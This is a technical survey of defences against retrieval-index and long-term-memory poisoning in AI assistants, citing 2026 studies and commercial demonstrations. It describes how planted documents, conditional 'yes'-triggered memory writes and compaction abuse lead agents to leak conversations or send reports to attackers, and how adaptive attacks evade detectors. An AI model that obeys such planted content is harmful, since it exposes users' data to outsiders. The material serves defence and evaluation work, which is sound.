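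The consulting firm could keep client-editable documents and the assistant's summaries of emails and web pages out of the shared index. It could put this material in a second index that the assistant searches only when an employee asks for it, and have a person approve anything moved into the shared index. This would take staff time and make answers less complete. Both effects will vary by organisation, and the poisoning studies do not measure them.

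This control also has gaps. An employee can deliberately upload a false document or paste in a stranger's text without checking it. Some systems are built to search material that anyone can write. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and a firm that indexes Wikipedia cannot restrict who edits it.

### Labelling sources

If outside documents have to stay in the index, the system can at least record who supplied them. It should identify the source from the account or website that delivered the document and ignore any source named in the text, because an attacker who supplies a document controls all of its contents. It should then label every chunk of the document, and any summary the assistant writes from it, with that source.

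A label is most useful when software outside the model enforces a rule based on it. For example, the search could leave out client documents when an employee asks about the firm's bank details. If a session retrieves an outside passage, it has read untrustworthy input under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, and the application could then require approval for outgoing email. Only adding the label to the prompt is much weaker, because Ye and colleagues found that models' internal representation of a passage's role depends more on how the passage is written than on its markers.

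Source labels add little computing time. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes a filter that can also use a trust score for each source. Adding the score raised the average time per question from 11.91 to 12.22 milliseconds. The paper presents the score only as a mechanism and claims no improvement in detection, so how much protection it adds is still unmeasured. A label also cannot show that a document is true. If someone uploads a false policy from a trusted colleague's account, the label will still correctly name the colleague.

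### Cleaning markup

Web pages can contain text that readers don't see but that a text extractor passes to the model. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark of 6,200 social-media-style pages, to test how well simple cleaning removes such text. The pages carried instructions in five places: hidden text, off-screen text, image descriptions, labels for screen readers, and zero-width characters.

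Guo and Wei combined three defences. A sanitiser removed or neutralised hidden and off-screen elements before indexing. Unicode normalisation removed invisible characters and replaced look-alike ones. At answer time, the system required a citation in every sentence and regenerated any sentence that lacked one. Without these defences, the models followed the injected instruction for 24.9% of questions, averaged over the five hiding places. The sanitiser alone lowered this to 13.1%, normalisation alone to 21.3%, and all three defences together to 4.7%.

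The defences worked better for some hiding places than others, which the averages don't show. Normalisation accounted for most of the protection against invisible characters, cutting attack success from 23.2% to 7.8%, but it did almost nothing for the other hiding places. The sanitiser barely affected instructions in screen-reader labels. Anyone who buys or builds a cleaner should therefore test it on each hiding place separately.

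Cleaning adds little delay. The sanitiser added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5. Together they slightly worsened the ranking of search results and lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about 2 percentage points.

Guo and Wei also tested attackers who adapt, using 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages. With all the defences on, the original payloads succeeded for 4.3% of questions and the adapted ones for 5.4%. The rise is small, but these attackers did not have full knowledge of the system's prompts, and the language models were older, with downloadable weights.

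Nearly half of the attacks that still succeeded in the main benchmark used plainly visible instructions in the body of the page. A cleaner that preserves visible text will keep those instructions. It will also keep visible false statements, so it offers no protection against PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG.

### Detecting planted clusters

If an attacker plants several texts for the same question, those texts tend to resemble one another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this similarity to search an index for planted documents before anyone queries it. Their method links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and then discards every link whose similarity is below a threshold:

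$$\tau=\mu+z\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the average similarity of a sample of links, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $z$ is set to 2.5. If the average were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.08, only links above 0.80 would remain. The method then flags every group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another.

Removing the flagged documents cut the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer from 97% to 6% in a test against PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, a dataset of 5.2 million Wikipedia texts. Scanning a smaller collection of about 58,000 documents took one minute, while a detector that examines each document separately took 13 minutes and another took more than ten hours. The scan happens before the collection is used, so it doesn't slow down answers.

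CleanBase wrongly flagged about 2% of legitimate documents on average across six datasets, but on HotpotQA the rate was 4%, or roughly 209,000 documents. Most questions were unaffected because other documents contained the same information. Jin and colleagues also wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. For these questions, the share of source documents that the search found fell from 93.8% to 85.0% after CleanBase's removals. A firm's index may well hold the only copy of a contract or policy, so quarantining flagged documents for review would be safer than deleting them.

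Adaptive attacks make CleanBase much less effective. When attackers who knew the general approach reworded their texts to be less alike, CleanBase missed 20% of the planted documents, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 20% of target questions. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector and the RAG system got 96% of their documents past it and succeeded on 37% of questions, close to the 39% they achieved with no defence.

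Jin and colleagues point out that such adaptations also make the attack less effective. On a finance dataset, reducing PoisonedRAG from five texts to two lowered its success from 42% to 29% before any defence was applied. But CorruptRAG was designed to work with a single text, and one or two texts cannot form the group of three that CleanBase detects. The method is therefore useful against bulk planting, such as many near-identical pages promoting one supplier, but not against a single well-written document.

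### Filters that run with each question

A system can also filter the retrieved passages each time somebody asks a question. Kumar and Sahaym ran several such filters on the same sets of candidate documents, using an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The table gives the computational overhead of four of them. Two of the four use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so strange wording tends to score high.

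| What the filter checks | Legitimate documents blocked | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| Perplexity differences within a passage, and similarity to the question (RAGuard) | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| Unusually similar groups among the results (first stage of TrustRAG) | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Contradictions between passages | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

The perplexity filter blocks very few legitimate documents, but it missed every one of the original PoisonedRAG passages, which are fluent. Chang and colleagues' optimised strings looked unnatural at first, but after the researchers adapted them, the planted texts scored as more natural than the clean documents. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate by less than 10 percentage points on most benchmarks, and adapting the attack recovered the loss.

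Published results for these filters are often too favourable. PoisonedRAG's code puts a copy of the target question into each planted text, which gives a filter an easy clue. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed that 8 of 21 published evaluations used texts with this clue. When they removed the copied question from the original planted texts, the search still returned 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report how many legitimate documents the filter would block at the setting used. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter missed 97.7% of documents planted by an attacker who knew how it worked.

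A defence can also cause wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions on clean and poisoned collections, each with and without a defence. Some defences prevented attacks on certain questions but led the system to give the attacker's answer on other questions. This is hard to see in an overall attack success rate, because the prevented and introduced failures partly cancel out.

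The consulting firm can run the same four-way comparison on a copy of its index, using harmless false facts such as an invented office closing date. Someone who knows which defences are on should write the planted documents, and the test should include both single documents and groups. The questions should be ones that employees actually ask. For each question, the tester should record separately whether the search returned the planted passage and whether the answer changed. If the search returned the passage but the model ignored it, the passage could still change answers when the firm upgrades to a different model, because it will still be in the index.

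## Limiting what an agent writes to long-term memory

Memory poisoning is an attack that causes an assistant to save false or harmful content in its long-term memory. Restricting who can add documents protects the office assistant's memory much less than it protects the index, because people choose most of the documents in the index, but the assistant decides most of what goes into its memory, usually without asking anyone.

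### Facts, experiences and procedures

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the month a client's financial year ends. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out. The office assistant might note that a supplier's website rejected a scanned invoice but accepted a PDF. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, or skills, such as the steps for preparing a monthly expense report.

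Procedural memory is the most dangerous of these to poison because it stores skills, which tell the agent what to do. A bad step in a skill runs whenever the agent uses that skill, much like a bad line in an instruction file, whereas a false fact does harm only if a later task makes it relevant and the model relies on it.

### Four ways an entry gets into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what triggers the write and who decides its content.

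The first is an explicit instruction, where the user asks the agent to remember something and it stores what the user said without further judgement. Outside text reaches memory this way when an email or web page contains something that reads like such a request and the agent treats it as the user's. In a conditional version, the outside text tells the agent to save an entry once the user gives some common reply, such as "yes", so that the request appears to come from the user.

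The second channel is a standing policy in the system prompt, often a vague one, to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any incoming content can trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the policy, so an attacker doesn't need to include a command. A false statement about company procedure or an invented record of a successful task may be enough if it looks worth saving.

Compaction, the third channel, condenses a long history into a short summary. The software starts it when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the model chooses what to keep, guided by a compaction prompt. The history mixes the user's messages with emails and web pages, and compaction prompts typically don't require the model to keep these sources separate. A claim that appears several times tends to look important and end up in the summary. Outside text also helps fill the context window, so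 its author can influence when compaction happens.

The fourth channel turns a completed task into a skill. A new workflow, a recovery from an error or a user's correction can trigger this, and the agent decides which steps to keep. If one of the steps came from an outside file, the agent will save it with the others. Some agents also revise a skill after each use and count every step that ran without an error as validated, which can entrench a bad step.

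In the last three channels, the model infers what to save and can make mistakes even without an attacker. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two agents and found that, when they stored a proposal the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result, in which the stored version of a claim was sometimes more confident than the user's. A stranger's claim could also gain credibility this way when an agent stores it.

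### How often the attacks work

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, the agent carries out an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, and the outside content it reads contains a planted instruction. After the session, a language model checks whether the agent's memory contains that instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the researchers open a new session with a related request and check whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry.

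The tests covered two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Averaged over attack types, writes succeeded in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. The table gives the write rate, the share of successful writes that influenced the later session, and the product of the two, which is the share of all cases in which both steps succeeded. OpenClaw has no channel for turning tasks into skills.

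| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Then influenced | Both | HERMES: written | Then influenced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim saved by compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
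| Invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

The write rate alone can be a misleading measure of how well an attack works. OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the attacks were about equally successful overall (67.89% × 13.79% ≈ 9.4% for conditional commands and 18.25% × 44.23% ≈ 8.1% for explicit ones). The write rate also understates the gap between the two agents. HERMES saved planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but on the five attack types that both agents allow, its average success rate for the whole attack was about eight times as high (44.0% against 5.3%).

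Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES has a more permissive write policy and compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that outside content easily reaches because it is less than a page of text. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a planted entry is always in the context, in the position that models learn to give the most authority. OpenClaw, by contrast, reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

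These explanations fit the results, especially the difference in plausible false facts. But the researchers compared two whole agents instead of changing one setting at a time, so the benchmark can't show how much a firm would gain by changing only the write policy or only the loading. The rates also come from a single open-weight model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers supplied the payload in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. The later request was always related to the planted entry, and the researchers did not measure effects over many sessions.

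Newer models differ widely in whether they save and use a planted rule. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* reports tests from October 2026 on 29 model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The user asked the agent to save any compliance rules it found in a document collection, which contained a false rule about forwarding email. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the rule. Seven versions later leaked data in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more leaked it in some runs. GPT-5 leaked data in one run of ten, while its successor GPT-5.1 leaked it in all ten. A firm should therefore repeat these tests whenever it changes models.

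### Why injection detectors miss plausible false facts

Dash and colleagues also ran four prompt injection detectors on the benchmark. They divided the attacks into strong-signal ones, which contain recognisable patterns such as a command to remember something, and weak-signal ones, which read like ordinary content. The best detector overall, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to inspect the text. It caught 84.44% of strong-signal attacks but only 42.50% of weak-signal ones, and it flagged 1% of harmless cases. Two of the others flagged about half of the harmless cases.

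Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped little. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 67.67% to 61.60%. The rate for PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, rose from 38.33% to 47.67%. The adapted PIGuard caught the two types of attack about equally often but still missed more than half of each.

A plausible false fact escapes these detectors because, like the altered invoice, it contains no injected instruction. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Its memory system screened every write with a filter that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections, but it refused none of 360 poisoned memories.

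Many memory systems extract the important facts from a conversation and reword them before storage, but an attack can survive this process. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) describes an attack designed to do so. In up to 95% of attempts, a later request containing a chosen trigger phrase produced the result the attacker wanted.

Some attacks also can't be detected from any single entry. A different paper called *MemPoison* (2026) points out that a check made before an entry is saved can cover the proposed entry and the current memory, but not how the agent will later combine entries. For example, one entry might describe the attacker's address as belonging to the firm's auditor, and another might record that auditors receive the quarterly reports. Either could pass the check, but together they would lead the agent to send the reports to the attacker.

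### Demonstrations on commercial products

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory to send out the user's conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack on the macOS app. Every new chat loaded the saved instruction, and ChatGPT then used invisible images to send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server.

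OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report, from May 2024, as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. That report covered only false memories. After a second report in June demonstrated continuous data theft, OpenAI released an update in September that blocked the use of images to leak data. According to Rehberger, websites could still write memories after that update.

Web pages could still plant memories in ChatGPT in 2025. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes doing this through pages where visitors can post text, such as news sites with comment sections. The attack worked even though ChatGPT read web pages with a separate model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable listed the flaw as unpatched. OpenAI patched ZombieAgent, an attack that combined memory with connected accounts, in December 2025, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent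 Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). That patch does not establish that web content can no longer write memories.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025) describes Rehberger's attack on Google's Gemini, which used a conditional command. Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted content, so the malicious document made it put a condition in its summary, and an ordinary reply from the user then triggered the write to memory. The demonstration stored a false age and other invented personal details.

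Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini showed a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it wrote a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the change. Rehberger promised to update his post if Google fixed the problem, and a year later the post recorded no fix. Like OpenAI, Google had already closed a known route for leaking data. Techzine reports that it did this by restricting the links Gemini could display, and that it took no further steps against delayed tool calls.

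*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, demonstrated an attack through the compaction channel. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents and kept the default prompts. When a session ends, the service has a model summarise the conversation, including the text of any web page the agent read. It then adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions, and developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days. The payload on a web page targeted only the summarising step, so the user saw a normal answer. In later sessions, the agent silently sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

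Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon replied that its Guardrails feature protects effectively when the prompt-attack policy is on. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, so the demonstration did not test Amazon's claim. The claim is more plausible for payloads that contain explicit instructions, as this one did, than for payloads that state a false fact.

In October 2025, the security company LayerX found another way to write to ChatGPT's memory, which it called "Tainted Memories". The attack uses none of the four channels, because the model never has to obey any text. When a user who is logged in to ChatGPT opens a malicious page, the page makes the browser send ChatGPT a forged request with the user's credentials, and that request writes the memory. This is cross-site request forgery, a long-known web flaw. Better model training would not help, so the ChatGPT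 website has to fix it by rejecting requests that other sites trigger.

In LayerX's example, the planted entry led ChatGPT to add code from an outside server to a program the user had asked for. The user still had to run the program, and ChatGPT showed a warning that was easy to miss. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details. Published accounts contain no reply from OpenAI and no report of a fix. A reviewer listing the ways entries can get into memory should therefore include the memory's ordinary web interfaces as well as everything the model reads.

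### Narrow write rules

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before the agent stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before the entry affects a decision. Narrow write rules belong to the first group and are the simplest to introduce. Instead of letting the office assistant save anything relevant, the consulting firm could limit it to a few kinds of information, such as preferred language, working hours and current projects, and only from messages the employee typed. The firm could also forbid entries about payment details, login procedures, permissions and document recipients.

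A rule in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. The application can enforce part of the rule more reliably by giving the model a memory tool with fixed fields and no room for free text. It can also leave tool results out of the history it passes to the compaction step. Some outside text will still get through, because the assistant's replies may repeat what it read.

These limits also make the assistant forget useful things. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends setting the filter according to how much harm a missing entry would do. A casual chat assistant can safely lose some details, but a medical agent must not miss a patient's drug allergy. That allergy may well appear only in a letter from another hospital, which would be excluded by a rule that saves information only from the user's own messages.

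### User confirmation

Rehberger recommends that an assistant get the user's explicit confirmation before saving a memory. The user should confirm outside the chat, for example with a button that the application displays next to the exact text of the entry and its source. A "yes" typed into the conversation is not enough, because conditional commands can use that reply as their trigger.

Asking users to confirm each write interrupts them, and they may approve too readily, as most developers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Asking only when outside text is in the context would reduce the interruptions, but perhaps not by much, because most sessions of an office assistant involve some email or document. Confirmation also works poorly for compaction at the end of a session, when the user may already have left, and for a skill with twenty steps, only one of which is harmful.

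### Quarantine

When nobody is available to confirm an entry, the system can hold it in a separate store that later sessions do not load. The employee could review the held entries once a week, but the review takes time and the assistant would lack the information until then. The firm could shorten the queue by automatically releasing an entry when several sources agree with it, but *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an attacker can fake such agreement by planting several untrusted items. Automatic release would therefore require sources that a single outsider cannot write to.

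The system should also quarantine the document that led to the entry. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, removing the agent's tool for recalling memories stopped the attack completely on eight of nine open-weight models in the main experiment. In a separate test, three other models without that tool found the original document again, rebuilt the instruction from it and leaked data in 32.5 to 97.5% of their runs.

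### Source labels

A less drastic option is to label each entry with its source, as with outside documents in the index, and restrict its use according to that label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach. Platform metadata determines what an entry can authorise, however trustworthy its wording sounds, and the system checks this when the agent tries to act. An entry from a stranger's email could then still help answer a question but could not justify a payment by itself.

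Using labels to rank search results is cruder. *Utility Under Attack* examined a system that added a similarity score, worth at most 0.45, to a source score, and an entry from an untrusted source lost 0.245. Before any other terms, a perfect match from an untrusted source would score only 0.45 − 0.245 = 0.205, which a trusted entry reaches with 0.205 / 0.45 ≈ 46% of the maximum similarity. A moderately relevant trusted entry would always rank above the best untrusted match, so the assistant could miss the right answer if it had arrived in an email.

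### Lineage tracking

When an agent derives a new memory entry from a labelled one, the source label doesn't automatically carry over. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured a version of this problem without an attacker. A filter that hid outdated records from the agent eliminated unsafe actions as long as the agent wrote nothing. When the agent could record its own decisions, it saved conclusions based on an outdated record as new, current entries, so the filter didn't hide them.

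Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, keep track of what each entry was derived from. Every entry carries a cryptographic signature that identifies its writer, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a list of its parents, meaning the texts in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. The system then calculates the new entry's trust level:

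$$t(c)=\max_{p}\;\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\;t(p)$$

Here $c$ is the new entry, $p$ is a parent, $t$ is the trust level and $w(p,c)$ is the parent's weight. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore gets the trust level of its least trusted parent, not counting parents with little influence.

Suppose the office assistant writes its note about the outside accountant after reading the stranger's calendar invitation (level 3, weight 0.8) and a message from the employee (level 0, weight 0.9). With a threshold of 0.3, the note gets level 3. Any later summary of the note also gets level 3 if the note's weight in it is above 0.3. When the assistant tries to email the quarterly report two weeks later, a gate outside the model detects that the accountant's address comes from a memory entry derived from external content. The firm can configure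 the gate to refuse, ask the employee, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or substitute an address from a trusted source.

Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage on three scripted attacks. With no defence, all three succeeded. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which the attacker's entry had no valid signature, but not the two in which the agent itself had signed the harmful entry. The full system stopped all three. Because the script fixed the agent's behaviour, these results show only that the rule works as designed. In a test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, the agent took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

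The usefulness results also come from scripts. MemLineage allowed all four harmless tasks, while a defense that withholds recalled memories blocked all four. A harder test used 13 actions that the user wanted and that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that blocks every sensitive action when the context contains untrusted text allowed none of them. MemLineage's gate, which checks the source of each important argument, such as the recipient and the amount, let 9 of the 13 complete and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The checks take less than a millisecond.

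Tracking fails when the list of parents is incomplete. If the software does not record that the agent read the invitation, the note has no parents and the system treats it as trusted. A language model can estimate each parent's weight, but an attacker can then try to push that weight below the threshold. A parent's influence also fades over repeated summaries. In one scripted case, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, so the fifth summary had a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 and lost its external label because the threshold was 0.3.

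Giving every text in the context a weight of 1 avoids both problems with weights, and Ouyang and Hou used this setting for their main results. But over months of use, it would mark many of the assistant's notes as external merely because an email was open when the assistant wrote them. A stricter mode also refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents. This closes the first gap, but it blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

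*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that MemLineage never lets information from an untrusted source justify an action, even when the information is legitimate. For instance, a supplier's new bank details may exist only in the supplier's email. The option to ask the user partly answers this objection, but the user then has to check the account number another way, such as by calling the supplier on a number already on file, because the email alone can't show whether it is genuine.

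## Measuring how a poisoned memory affects later sessions

A poisoned memory does harm only if a later session loads it and the agent acts on it, so measuring how often attacks write to memory is not enough. The agent's final action alone doesn't show which part of the system stopped the attack or let it through.

### Written, retrieved and used

A test of memory poisoning should record three outcomes for each planted item. The item counts as written if the memory holds the false claim, in any wording, when the first session ends. It counts as retrieved if the system places it in the context of a later session, and as used if the agent's answer or action in that session serves the attacker's aim.

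$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{written and retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate covers only the attempts that passed the stage before.

Systems with similar overall attack success rates can differ greatly at each stage. In the shopping scenario that Xie and colleagues tested, GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0% of the planted items but used nearly all of those, and 34.6% of attacks succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3% but often failed to act on them, and 28.4% succeeded. GLM-5.1's only real protection was that it stored so few planted items, so any change that made it store more would have raised its overall attack success rate by almost as much.

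Xie and colleagues also found that most failed writes were explicit refusals (71.3%) and that most failed retrievals happened because the agent never searched the store (79.4%). Stores that load by default delivered the planted text every time, compared with about half the time for stores that the agent has to search. The attacker's aim mattered even more. Attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change an action and 6.8% for those meant to change the agent's preferences between options. The best of four injection detectors flagged 14.8% of attacks in the first session and 36.2% when the stored text came back in the later one.

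### Six models and 700 planted memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages on more recent models. Their attack hides text in a document to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, which has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal, and drew on 15 kinds of source such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change how the assistant talks, such as making it favour a brand. In the other 200, it was to change what an agent does, such as making it upload exported files to an outside server.

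They compared two ways of managing memory. In one, the assistant saves memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The separate program stored fewer false memories with all six models. With GPT-5.5, the share fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for conversational goals and from 91.5% to 46.5% for agent actions.

For the later stages, the researchers tested 400 of the goals in new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to load, and another model judged whether the assistant had used the false one. On agent actions, this judge agreed with human reviewers 97.5% of the time.

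The table gives the results for agent actions when the assistant saved its own memories and the later request was related. The product column multiplies the three rates. The last column gives the end-to-end rate from the paper's appendix, which covers five of the six models and includes attempts where the memory write failed.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved | Product | End to end |
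|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 78.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67.3% | – |

Pulipaka and colleagues' headline figure is that poisoned memories cause the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of evaluations. This figure comes from the fourth column and applies only to related requests, after the system has retrieved the memory. The paper's introduction describes the same range as a retrieval rate, but the retrieval rates were 94 to 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of the poisoned memories it retrieved, but it stored so few that the whole attack succeeded about 6.5% × 94% × 60% ≈ 3.7% of the time.

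The appendix roughly confirms this estimate, although the rates at each stage differ. Sonnet stored the false memory in 3 of 100 related cases, then retrieved and used all three. With only three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%. An attacker who could try several versions of the text would have succeeded in 8% of cases. For GPT-5.4, the product is well above the appendix's figure, mainly because the appendix reports a write rate of 81% for these cases instead of 97%.

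Sonnet's resistance also did not extend to conversation, a weakness that tests of dangerous actions alone would have missed. It stored 64.2% of the false memories meant to change what it says, and the full attack succeeded in 52% of related cases.

Some of the resistance comes from the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document layout and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. Sonnet stayed comparatively robust against action goals even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training explains some of the difference. The researchers also tried attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had picked attacks that already worked, so these trials confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often a new attack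 would succeed.

### Related and unrelated requests

Unrelated requests rarely activated the false memories. For agent actions, the model choosing the memories loaded the false one for 13 to 18% of unrelated requests, and the end-to-end rate never exceeded 5%. For conversational goals, the end-to-end rate never exceeded 1%. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background, such as a user's preference or a step in a workflow, because the agent can then follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked.

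This protection depends on how the system selects memories. A similarity search returned the false action memories for nearly every unrelated request. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that attacks on Gemini would succeed for 27.5% of unrelated requests with such a search. That is probably too high, because they took the rate of use from only 12 cases in which the selecting model had judged the memory relevant. When they loaded every memory into Gemini's context, the attack succeeded for 7% of unrelated requests.

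Agents that didn't use a false memory mostly ignored it without comment. Sonnet was the exception, refusing openly in 49 of 200 agent runs. An ignored entry stays in storage after a harmless session, and a later request may activate it.

An independent retest produced lower rates than those in the table. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this attack, which they call Sleeper, on 12 combinations of agent and memory software, with GPT-5.4 as the default model. On average, 35.7% of attempts succeeded. The tasks and software differed from those in the original test, so the gap doesn't mean that either result is wrong.

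The same retest shows how easily the rates for each stage can be multiplied incorrectly. Sleeper had a write rate of 40.6% and a retrieval rate of 80.5%. Their product would limit success to 32.7% even if the agent used every memory it retrieved, yet the measured success rate was higher. This is because the retrieval rate covered all attempts, including those in which the harmful part had not survived writing. The write rate should be multiplied by the retrieval rate among only the attempts in which the harmful part survived.

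The stages can also interfere with each other. Across four attacks and four memory systems, Zang and colleagues found that edits meant to make a text easier to retrieve reduced the rate at which it was written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Rewording during the write step then reduced the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%. A team that measures each stage with a different text could therefore get the overall rate badly wrong.

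### Warnings in the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the prompt. The first added a short warning in the system prompt against saving memories from documents, and the second used a longer warning written by an automated optimiser. The third put markers around the document and a reminder after it, and the fourth combined the markers with the short warning. They then reran their search for an attack text, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the share of conversational memories that each model stored under the original attack and under the adapted one.

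| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 96.8% → 93.2% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
| Optimised warning | 0.0% → 2.6% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6% → 84.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
| Short warning and markers | 16.0% → 26.4% | 1.8% → 2.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

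The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek under the optimised warning, but this does not change the conclusion. Gemini stored almost nothing under any of the four defences. Sonnet stored up to 21.0% with the short warning and nothing with the others.

No single defence worked for every model. The optimised warning was best for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, while markers protected Kimi much better against the adapted attack. In several cases the adapted text succeeded less often than the original, so a tester should run both and report the higher success rate.

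The two warnings did not stop the models from saving memories when a user asked directly. But none of those 70 test requests involved documents, so we don't know whether an assistant would still save something useful from a file at the user's request. The researchers also did not test deletion, user review or source labels, so we can't tell from their results how prompt warnings compare with those controls.

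### Following one memory through many sessions

An assistant in daily use keeps adding to its memory after an attack, so testing a single follow-up request may not be representative. In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed planted text through longer sequences of tasks, which they call trajectories. The benchmark has 155 trajectories of 3 to 60 sessions, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In the main tests, they added one payload to one tool result in the first session. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks and updated its memory after each one.

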